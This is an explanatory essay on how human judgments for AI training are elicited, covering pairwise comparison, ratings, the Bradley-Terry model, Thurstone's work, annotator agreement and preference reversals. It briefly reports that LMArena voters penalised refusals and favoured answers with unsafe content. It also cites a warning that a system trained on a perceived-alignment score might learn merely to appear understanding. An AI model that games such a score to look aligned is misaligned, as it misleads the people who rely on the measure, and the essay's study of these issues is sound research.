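# Choosing How to Ask: Elicitation Methods and the Kinds of Human Knowledge in AI Alignment Data

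## What people can be asked, and what their answers can show

Companies that build AI systems depend on human judgment, both to train the systems and to find out how well they work. They pay people to choose between two replies, to score a text for harmfulness, to list the mistakes in a draft or to estimate what will happen. An elicitation method is the way of asking: the question itself, the options on the screen and the form the answer has to take. The choice of method matters because people's answers depend on it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points to a large survey literature in which small changes of wording shift the answers substantially. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model toward answers that people's judgments favor.)

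The question a researcher asks can greatly affect what people's answers show. For example, a user of HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs. A language model given the same question answered that the surgery might improve the condition but that nobody could guarantee it. A researcher could ask people five things about the model's answer: whether it is better than the doctor's, how good it is from one to five, what is wrong with it, what matters when a patient asks such a question, and whether the patient will be better off.

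Almost anyone can answer the first two questions, which is part of the problem. The exchange comes from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), in which four physicians graded AI answers to 150 such questions. A selection was then shown to 300 lay people, alongside doctors' answers. The participants found the AI's answers easier to understand. They also rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow the advice. Three "maybe" votes from the four physicians were enough to class an answer as low-accuracy, so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The model is also several generations old, and its error rate is out of date. But a lay reader still can't tell whether a fluent paragraph about lungs is true just by reading it.

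Finding errors in medical answers takes medical knowledge. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three doctors judge 70 pairs of answers to real questions about drugs, collected at a German hospital. In each pair, physicians wrote one answer and ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model, wrote the other. The specialist, who had 23 years of experience, found false information in 39 of the 70 ChatGPT answers. A doctor with four years of experience found it in 23, and one with one year found it in 32. In one answer, ChatGPT described a brand of insulin as a painkiller.

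A different sort of question matters in such a case, such as whether a frightened patient should get a blunt no or a gentle maybe, or how to weigh a needless operation against a little hope. A patient may have as much to contribute to such questions as a surgeon.

Even good doctors can only predict whether a patient will be better off. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, gave some of its clinicians an AI tool that reads their notes during a visit and flags likely mistakes. For *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), 108 physicians reviewed a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where clinicians had it. A later randomized trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients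 and counted treatment failures within 14 days. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, reviewers again preferred the care given with the tool. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Patients' recovery therefore cannot be inferred from physicians' judgments of their care. The better decisions may still have helped, since treatment failed so rarely in both groups that an improvement would have been hard to detect.

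### Five kinds of knowledge

**Tastes** are what a person likes, such as an excited or a neutral tone in a chatbot. The correct answer to a question about taste depends only on what that person likes. People can still report their tastes wrongly, either because they answer carelessly or because they have no preference.

**Perceived quality** is how good something seems to the person judging it. Companies have good reason to measure it, since people stop using products that seem bad to them. But a person can honestly report that something seems good when it is bad, as with the medical answers that lay readers trusted.

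**Facts and expert standards** are the easiest to check. Whether a dose is safe doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Expert standards are what competent practitioners require of each other. For example, Penda's clinical team would not accept a patient examination as complete without vital signs. Researchers can check such judgments against a guideline or a panel of specialists, though guidelines can be out of date and panels can disagree.

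**Values and the reasons behind them** are harder to determine. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defines values as guiding principles that hold across situations and differ in importance, and preferences as comparative priorities among particular options. Its example is a professor whose digital assistant refuses a student's request for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The assistant has data on the professor's past refusals but not on the reason behind them, so it cannot tell that this time care for the student would have outweighed consistency. There is no answer key for values, but one can check whether a description of them is faithful by asking the person whether they recognize it and stand by it on reflection.

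**Beliefs about the future** have correct answers, but they can't be checked until later. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a doctor gives a patient a 70% chance of recovery and the patient does not recover, the doctor may still have been right. Only a long run of such estimates can show how good the doctor is at making them.

Coyne draws a distinction that complicates this list. Some standards hold whatever anyone thinks, like the correct dose of a medicine, while others are made up of a community's own beliefs, like whether a word is offensive. No laboratory test can show whether a word is offensive, but a good survey of the population can. So a claim about what most people find offensive can be false, even though nobody else can correct one person's taste.

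### The methods

| Method | What the person does | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Chooses the better of two items | A winner, sometimes with a tie or a strength |
| Rating | Gives one item a score on a fixed scale | A number for each item |
| Ranking | Puts several items in order | An order |
| Critique | Writes what is wrong or right with a particular item | Text about that item |
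| Rubric | Writes criteria, often with points, for grading answers | A list that others can apply to new answers |
| Interview | Answers open questions and follow-ups | An account of what matters to the person, and why |
| Forecast | States how likely an event is | A probability to compare with what happens |

The boundaries between these are not sharp. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, describes the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models. It ran from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no midpoint, so a person who saw no difference still had to favor one answer. The public leaderboard LMArena lets people call two answers about the same. Both methods are pairwise comparisons, but they will give different data on any pair that people find hard to tell apart.

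Lambert adds that nearly all developers end up training on pairs, which they reduce to a chosen and a rejected answer, and keep ratings as supplementary data. Written critiques hold more information but are harder to collect, and developers seldom use them. Pairs are attractive because a person can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either.

### Order, size, reliability and validity

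Ordinal data give only an order, while cardinal data also measure the size of the differences. In a race, for example, the finishing order is ordinal and the finishing times are cardinal. Ratings are often only ordinal, even though they are numbers. In Krichevsky and colleagues' study, three doctors rated answers for quality of information, and the median was 5 out of 5 for physicians' answers and 2 for ChatGPT's. These medians show that the doctors judged the physicians' answers better, but not that the answers were two and a half times as good. The step from 2 to 3 also may not mean as much to a judge as the step from 4 to 5.

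Reliability is how consistently the same question gets the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is how well an answer reflects what the question was meant to measure. A kitchen scale that shows 500 grams every time for the same 450-gram bag of flour is reliable, but its readings are not valid.

The same thing can happen with words. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to choose the more helpful reply. One annotator (a person paid to judge or label such material) reads "helpful" as informative, and another reads it as emotionally supportive. Each may give the same answers a month later and pass every test of consistency. If the developer meant informative, the second annotator's data consistently measure emotional support instead, and this can be discovered only by finding out how the annotators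 understood the word, not by repeating the question. Unreliable answers have other causes, including non-attitudes (answers from people who have no opinion) and constructed preferences (preferences people form while answering).

Researchers often measure reliability across people instead, by having several judge the same items. Krichevsky and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 when judges agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The same three doctors, looking at the same 70 pairs, reached very different levels of agreement depending on the question:

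| Question to the three doctors | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Which response is better? | 0.943 |
| How good is the information, from 1 to 5? | 0.789 |
| Does the response contain false information? | 0.486 |
| How good is the language, from 1 to 5? | −0.160 |

The doctors' near-perfect agreement on the first question does not make it the best one. Whether an answer contains a false statement has a correct answer, and the doctors disagreed about it partly because the specialist could see errors that the others missed. Their agreement on the first question may also reflect that they could tell which answers were ChatGPT's. The answers carried no labels, but the three doctors, who had all co-written the study, recognized ChatGPT's work in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases. A judge who always picked the human's answer, without reading the pharmacology, would have agreed with the others just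 as well. The alpha of 0.943 therefore cannot show that the physicians' answers were better, though the errors the doctors found do suggest it.

Coyne considers agreement a suitable check when everyone should converge on one standard, but not when the purpose is to record how a population differs. For example, two people can like different tones in a chatbot without either making an error that better training would remove.

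Validity is harder to test, because it requires some independent evidence about the thing being measured. Hegemann and colleagues built a 13-statement questionnaire on how far an AI system seems to understand its user's values and act on them. They tested it by showing people systems meant to differ in this respect. A careful self-driving car scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than a risky one, and a travel agent that recommended sights in London, England, scored 0.83 higher than one that recommended sights in London, Ontario. The questionnaire clearly detects some difference, but an agent that confuses two cities has made a mistake and does not obviously have the wrong values. Scores on the six-statement short form also correlated strongly with people's trust in the system (0.73), so it remains somewhat unclear how much of the score reflects values and how much reflects competence. Hegemann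 and colleagues say that they measure perceived alignment, and warn that a system trained to raise the score might learn to appear understanding.

### From judgments to a trained model

RLHF uses human judgments to train a model in stages. People judge the model's answers, usually by choosing the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments and to give any answer a single score. It usually does this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts how often one item beats another into a difference between their scores. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that score high. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the choices directly.

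A single number therefore combines everything that influenced the judges. Lambert's list of influences includes honesty, tone, format and length, along with the judge's culture and the interface on the screen. Richer methods of asking do not automatically avoid this problem. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained reward models on six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations of good behavior and corrections of bad behavior. For a rating, the reward model learned to reproduce the number. A correction became a pair in which the corrected version beat the original, and a demonstration became a pair in which it beat random behavior. All six types could work, but a computer simulated the feedback, in robot and driving tasks, so the experiment does not show how well people can supply it. It does show that turning a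 correction into a pair leaves out the reason for the correction.

How annotators understand their role also affects what their judgments are evidence of. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time for, supply evidence about a fact or a community's views, or act as a representative group with a right to decide. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the first role, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suggests the second. Asking whether the system should be able to produce a given output suggests the third.

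Two of the best-known early projects differed on whose standards annotators should apply. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a 2022 model, to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly by how well their labels agreed with the researchers' own. The same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Both projects recorded choices between answers, but OpenAI's data reflect the developers' standards as applied by annotators, while Anthropic's reflect the workers' own. Coyne suspects that annotators often disagree partly because vague instructions leave them to guess their role. That is plausible, though Coyne offers no experiment to test it.

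### Preferences in place of values

Developers often say they aim to align AI with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers mean by this phrase. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers on training models with human feedback, and kept the 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two co-authors read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

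Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values. Most (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles. About 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% did not specify which group of people's values they referred to.

The review needs the same scrutiny as any other set of human judgments. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but two readers who each said "no" to a random 79% of the papers would agree on about 67% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 79% figure is therefore uncertain, but probably not uncertain enough to overturn the finding. Even if every disputed paper did define values, roughly two-thirds of the sample would not.

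The sampling is a bigger limitation. All four starting papers are by researchers at AI companies or their collaborators. Two have "human feedback" in their titles and a third has "human preferences", so papers that cite them will naturally lean toward preferences. The 82% describes that literature up to 2024, and a sample that started from moral philosophy would have looked different. Still, this literature is the closest to how companies train their models, and the substitution loses information there. Someone who picks the doctor's answer about lung surgery may like its directness, find it more convincing, know that the other answer is false, or believe that patients deserve a straight no. A file of chosen and rejected answers doesn't record which of these reasons led to the choice.

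## Choosing the better of two AI answers

Researchers were turning choices between pairs into scores long before chatbots existed. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things like the quality of handwriting and children's drawings. Handwriting quality has no standard unit, but a teacher can usually look at two samples and pick the better one.

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people are inconsistent. A teacher who compares the same two samples on different days will sometimes change her mind. She will do so often if the samples are about equally good, and almost never if one is much better. How often she prefers one sample therefore shows how far apart the two seem to her.

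To turn that share into a distance, Thurstone assumed that each sample seems a little better or worse from one occasion to the next, and that these impressions form a bell curve. One sample wins whenever its impression is the higher of the two, so we can calculate the distance between the centers of the two curves from how often it wins. The unit of distance is the width of the curves. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called this unit "frankly subjective", but pointed out that the method still allows checks of internal consistency.

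In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version with simpler arithmetic, based on a slightly different curve. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s for scoring tournaments, and chess ratings still work in much the same way. AI developers now use the Bradley–Terry model to turn people's choices into a reward model's scores.

### From wins to scores

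Each answer has a score, r. The probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A wins 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. If A wins 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference is ln 9, or about 2.20. Adding 5 to every score would change none of these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

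Researchers can check the formula against data. Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C equally often, then A should beat C 90% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no three scores will fit the data.

Several other conditions must hold for a score difference to represent a difference in quality. Thurstone's first requirement was to specify what the judges are comparing. This is fairly easy when they judge which weight is heavier, but much harder when they judge which answer is "better".

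The items must also be about equally hard to judge. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gave an example with three handwriting samples. People mostly agree about how good A is, agree less about B, and agree least about C. B can then beat A as often as C beats B, 71% of the time, even though the gap between B and C is one and a half times as wide as the gap between A and B. This happens because people's impressions of C vary so much. Thurstone thought equal ambiguity was a safe assumption for lifted weights but doubted that it held for English compositions, which are much more like chatbot answers.

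The percentage also depends on whose choices it counts. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone writes that the law ideally applies to one person who judges every pair several hundred times. AI developers typically collect only one or a few judgments of each pair, from many different people, and the reward model fills the gaps by learning which features of a text tend to win. Thurstone thought it reasonable to pool a group's judgments as long as the group was not "split in some curious way". A 75% win rate could mean that every judge picks A three times out of four, or that three-quarters of the judges always pick A and the rest always pick B. The formula gives a difference of 1.10 in both cases, even though a quarter of the judges in the second case reliably prefer B.

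Finally, people press the wrong key or stop paying attention. One of the early projects described below, by Christiano and colleagues, assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption even a hopeless answer wins 5% of its comparisons, and the same win rates imply larger differences:

| How often A wins | Score difference, no random answers | Score difference, 10% random answers |
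|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 95% | 2.94 | No upper limit |

The differences at the top of the scale thus depend heavily on a guess about carelessness. They also measure how consistently people choose A, not how much better they think it is. An answer with one typo corrected might win 99% of comparisons, a score difference of about 4.6, without being much more useful.

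### Video clips, summaries and chatbot answers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. A contractor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called a tie or pressed "can't tell". A tie counted as half a win for each clip, and the researchers discarded the pairs that people couldn't judge. As the robot trained on a reward model learned from these judgments, contractors compared new clips of its behavior. Each judgment took three to five seconds. The researchers trained a one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour.

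"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of scores mainly because the researchers had found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them. This reason came from their experience, not from a reported experiment. They did test both kinds of data with a computer in place of the human judge. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a lot, but neither method was consistently better in the Atari games.

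The instructions left contractors little room for their own tastes. The general instruction was to select the clip "in which better things happen", and a guide defined "better" for each task. For the one-legged robot, contractors judged movement to the right first and used height to break ties. Before judging the Atari games, they had to play for five minutes. Their choices recorded how well they could see and apply a standard the researchers had already written down.

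Such a guide is harder to write for text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers chose the better of two summaries. They agreed with each other 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs, to about 85%. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was noise that averages out. The researchers thought much of the noise arose because the comparisons were difficult and subjective.

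InstructGPT extended the method to general requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each request. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. This saves a lot of labor, but the pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the particular examples too closely and predicted new choices worse. Keeping each ranking's pairs together solved the problem.

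The labelers had several pages of instructions for judging whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. They had to infer what the user wanted, since they had not written most of the requests. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested considering which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues say the evaluation priorities were the ones they, as researchers, really cared about. A helpful answer with a false statement in it could therefore win a comparison in training and lose the same comparison in evaluation, even if nobody had changed their mind about the answer.

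InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ignoring ties, they would agree this often if each independently picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time. A second group, hired without the first group's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening evidently wasn't necessary for this level of agreement. Reward models trained on some of the labelers predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and other labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. The scores therefore carried over to other people, at least those the same company had selected and instructed in the same way.

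The same year, Anthropic's workers produced the data usually called HH-RLHF, relying mostly on their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmless". By then pairwise comparison was the usual method. It was quick, it needed no agreed scale, and an existing formula could turn the results into a reward. But it did not record people's reasons for their choices.

### Finding out what the choices contain

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues used a three-step method to try to recover some of the reasons for people's choices from the data. They examined seven data sets, including HH-RLHF, votes on the LMArena leaderboard and votes on Reddit, excluding questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems.

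The first step finds how the two answers in a pair tend to differ. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. The resulting list represents the difference between the answers, but people cannot interpret it. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few features, then learns to describe each difference with about 4 of 32 possible features.

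In the second step, a language model looks at five pairs in which a given feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, such as "uses emojis". A second model uses that description to label 300 pairs that the first model has not seen. The researchers keep the feature only if the second model's labels match the feature's values better than chance would explain.

The third step fits a logistic regression to the human choices. The regression, which uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning. It controls for the difference in length, because people often favor longer answers and the effect of length could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of another feature.

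The first two steps identify a data set's *measurable preferences*, the features on which the paired answers differ, without using the human choices. The third step identifies its *expressed preferences*, the features that predict which answer people chose. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, researchers cannot learn from the data whether people would have preferred a traditional answer, however many people they ask.

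These features seem to capture much of what influenced the choices. Predicting choices from them gave about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also compared the features active in each pair with 5,000 explanations that some annotators had written for their choices. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Vague explanations can easily match an inactive feature, as the 33% shows, but the gap is large.

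The method finds only correlations, so an answer with headings might win because of the headings or because of something else that comes with them. Embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, which is one reason the researchers left out questions with right answers. The results therefore provide evidence about people's tastes, their perceptions of quality and perhaps their values, but very little about whether they can recognize facts.

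### The same instructions, different preferences

The data sets PRISM and Community Alignment aim to cover a wider range of human values. Both gave people the same instruction, to start conversations with a chatbot about values. But PRISM took the answers from 21 models, with settings that made the output more random, while Community Alignment told a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values.

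In PRISM, the answers to a question about abortion or religion differed mainly in tone and in whether the chatbot engaged with the question. A neutral tone raised an answer's chance of winning by 9 percentage points. Definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points, and refusing to express any opinion lowered it by 14. In Community Alignment, the answers were similar in style but differed in content. One might recommend a luxury trip and another a cheap one, or one might suggest concrete steps and another a change of attitude. Concrete steps raised the chance of winning by 17 points.

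A developer would learn little from PRISM about how people feel about luxury, because the two answers in a pair seldom differ on it. Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each project generated its answers. This is likely but not certain, because the people and their questions also differed. Giving the same questions to both procedures would settle it. A developer can run the first two steps before paying anyone to choose, to check whether the pairs differ in the ways that matter.

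Even when the pairs do differ in the right way, the choices are easy to misread. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to be chosen. It seems unlikely that the annotators didn't care about the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, so people were rejecting a digression. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalize sustainability even when people ask about it.

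Community Alignment also has the kind of split group that Thurstone warned about. Answers in paragraphs were 48 points less likely to win than answers in bullet points. Results like this lead developers to train chatbots to write lists. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, a preference that a single score for everyone would treat as noise. Because each choice in the data is linked to an annotator, the researchers could estimate each person's preference from up to 16 of that person's conversations. This slightly improved predictions of the person's other choices.

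### Refusals in two data sets

The data sets conflict most sharply over requests that a chatbot arguably should refuse. On LMArena, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature. In the strongest examples, one answer properly refused a toxic request, and people overwhelmingly chose the other, which often supplied unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the chance of winning by 14 points.

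Visitors to LMArena vote on answers to their own requests, so they have an obvious reason to vote against a refusal. Anthropic paid its workers to consider harmlessness. Because of this difference, the two groups' choices don't show that LMArena's users have worse values. An LMArena vote is good evidence of what satisfies the person asking, but poor evidence of what a chatbot should agree to do for anyone who asks. Developers who mix the two data sets, as is common, train their models on contradictory signals about the same behavior.

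Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest. They trained one reward model on the original votes and another on the altered ones, then tested both on picking the safe answer out of four. The first model was right 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the second was right 46.2% of the time. Other abilities, such as math, did not get worse. The same kind of change moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on the leaderboard's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, gained 112 points, enough to turn an even match into one it would win about 66% of the time.

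This fix is useful, but it overrides the voters' choices. The researchers decided that the safe answer should win and changed the data to match. They set the standard for safety themselves and used the voters' choices only to find where the problem was.

### Values and the features that come with them

In Community Alignment, sustainability and irrelevance tended to occur together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models infer when a value and a surface feature always occur together. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to practice family medicine. An assistant might learn that the patient values having a say in treatment, or it might learn to recommend family doctors.

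The researchers paired 11 values from moral philosophy and psychology, such as justice and avoiding harm, with 20 surface preferences, such as formal or informal language. In each trial, they showed a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose a formal assistant that promotes justice or an informal one that avoids harm. If it predicted the informal one, it was following the user's value rather than the style.

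Nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, with individual scores ranging from 23% to 40%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, and explicitly telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%. The models could match options to values when the researchers named the values, so they seem to have trouble working out which value explains a series of choices.

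A score of 30% isn't necessarily bad, because the user's earlier choices fit both the value and the style perfectly and so don't make the style a wrong answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that they deliberately tested a worst case. When they asked people to predict users' choices, people got 91% right, but the researchers had told them which value the user held. That result shows that the options expressed the intended values, but not how well people would do at the models' task.

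The experiment also differs from RLHF. The choices were constructed, a language model wrote the options, and the nine models saw the choices in a prompt instead of being trained on them. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones, so the 30% is not a reliable estimate for models in use today.

Adding more examples made almost no difference, which may be the most useful result for people who collect preference data. The models followed the value 31% of the time after 5 choices and 30% after 40. The 35 extra choices were of the same kind, so they added no information about which feature mattered. A single choice between a formal assistant that promotes justice and an informal one that avoids harm would have been much more informative. Developers can include such pairs or ask people why they chose as they did.

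### Teaching people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the formula by changing how people choose. Researchers usually look for a better formula when the two don't match. In the study, subjects watched a vehicle deliver goods on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. The subjects learned these rules, then chose between pairs of short paths.

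There are at least two sensible ways to make such a choice. People can compare the total points the vehicle earned along each path (partial return) or how far its decisions fell short of the best ones available (regret). Partial return favors a lottery winner over a loser, for example, while regret counts buying the ticket as a poor decision in both cases. Most RLHF work on tasks with many steps assumes that people choose by partial return, but in these experiments, people without guidance tended to choose by regret.

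The researchers tried three interventions. They showed some subjects the partial return or regret of each path, and they trained others to calculate one of the two. For a third group, they only changed the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret. They then checked whether the choices fit the intended formula better than a control group's did, and whether a reward model trained on those choices led to better driving.

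| Change | Intended formula | Subjects (control group) | Did choices fit better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the numbers | Partial return | 39 (42) | Yes | Yes |
| Showed the numbers | Regret | 43 (42) | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people | Partial return | 10 (10) | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 (10) | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Partial return | 10 (10) | Yes | Yes |
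| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Regret | 10 (10) | No clear change | Yes |
| Changed the question | Partial return | 9 (9) | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changed the question | Regret | 9 (9) | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the numbers is only a proof of concept, since a developer who already had the numbers would not need to ask anyone. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third formula significantly shifted people toward the regret formula instead. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the exact pattern could easily change in a larger study. The researchers judged the last column by comparing curves, without a statistical test.

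This experiment can show whether the interventions improved measurement or only made people comply, because everyone had learned the same rules and the researchers knew the true reward. If people's choices lead to a reward model that drives well, they contain more usable information about that reward. By this standard, most of the interventions improved measurement. But the people trained in partial return complied very well, and the reward model learned from their choices was still worse than the control group's, so a better fit to the formula did not guarantee a better measurement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to a mathematical weakness of partial return, which can make it impossible to determine the true reward.

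Some guidance of this kind is hard to object to, because "Which path do you prefer?" leaves people to guess what they are comparing. A more specific question meets Thurstone's first requirement. Christiano and colleagues gave similar guidance in 2017. Their formula added up the rewards within each clip, and they told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the player got there.

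The case for training people is weaker when the aim is to learn what they want from a chatbot. Nobody has taught them the true reward, so there is nothing to check the learned scores against. If a company trained Community Alignment's annotators to choose bullet points, agreement would rise and the Bradley–Terry model would fit better, but the data would no longer show the preference of the 18% who like paragraphs, even though they still held it. A company that trains its annotators would need outside evidence that the new scores are better, such as whether untrained users are happier with the resulting chatbot.

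## Rating and ranking the same answers

A developer can ask people to choose between two answers, or to score each one separately and see which scores higher. If people have a settled opinion of each answer and report it, both methods should produce the same winner, apart from occasional mistakes. Psychologists tested this assumption on bets long before there were chatbots and found it was wrong.

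### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs of bets such as these:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot pays $3.94, so neither is a better deal. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. No money changed hands. The results for six pairs were:

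| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but they priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Carelessness can't explain these reversals. Suppose students truly prefer the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes make mistakes when choosing or pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.295 to produce the results in the table, but it can't exceed 0.25. The closest possible value, p = 0.5, implies that the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but one was about 14 times as common as the other. The students weren't indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences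 whether or not they later reversed them.

In another experiment, 14 students played for real money, after careful individual instruction, and judged every bet three times. A student named a selling price for a bet, and a roulette wheel then determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise the student played the bet. This procedure rewarded honest prices, because asking for more than a bet was worth could only make a student miss a good offer, and asking for less could only make them accept a bad one. Even so, six students reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five did so sometimes.

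One student interviewed by Lichtenstein and Slovic chose the safe bet all three times and always priced it at 400 points, but he priced the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. Suppose he buys the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet he prefers, and sells that for 400. He again has neither bet but is 150 points poorer. The researchers interviewed eleven of the students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing an argument like this one. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt.

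Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average. Economists were skeptical because standard theories of choice do not allow for such reversals. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics, but the reversals persisted. Collins and James (2015) describe the effect as robust to Grether and Plott's changes of method, although they note that Cox and Grether made it less common in 1996. In some later experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went about equally in both directions, as random mistakes would. People who score chatbot answers usually get no comparable feedback.

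### Two explanations

One explanation is that people give more weight to whatever matches the form of the answer. Unlike choosing between bets, pricing a bet requires naming an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss. They usually adjust too little, so they price long shots too high.

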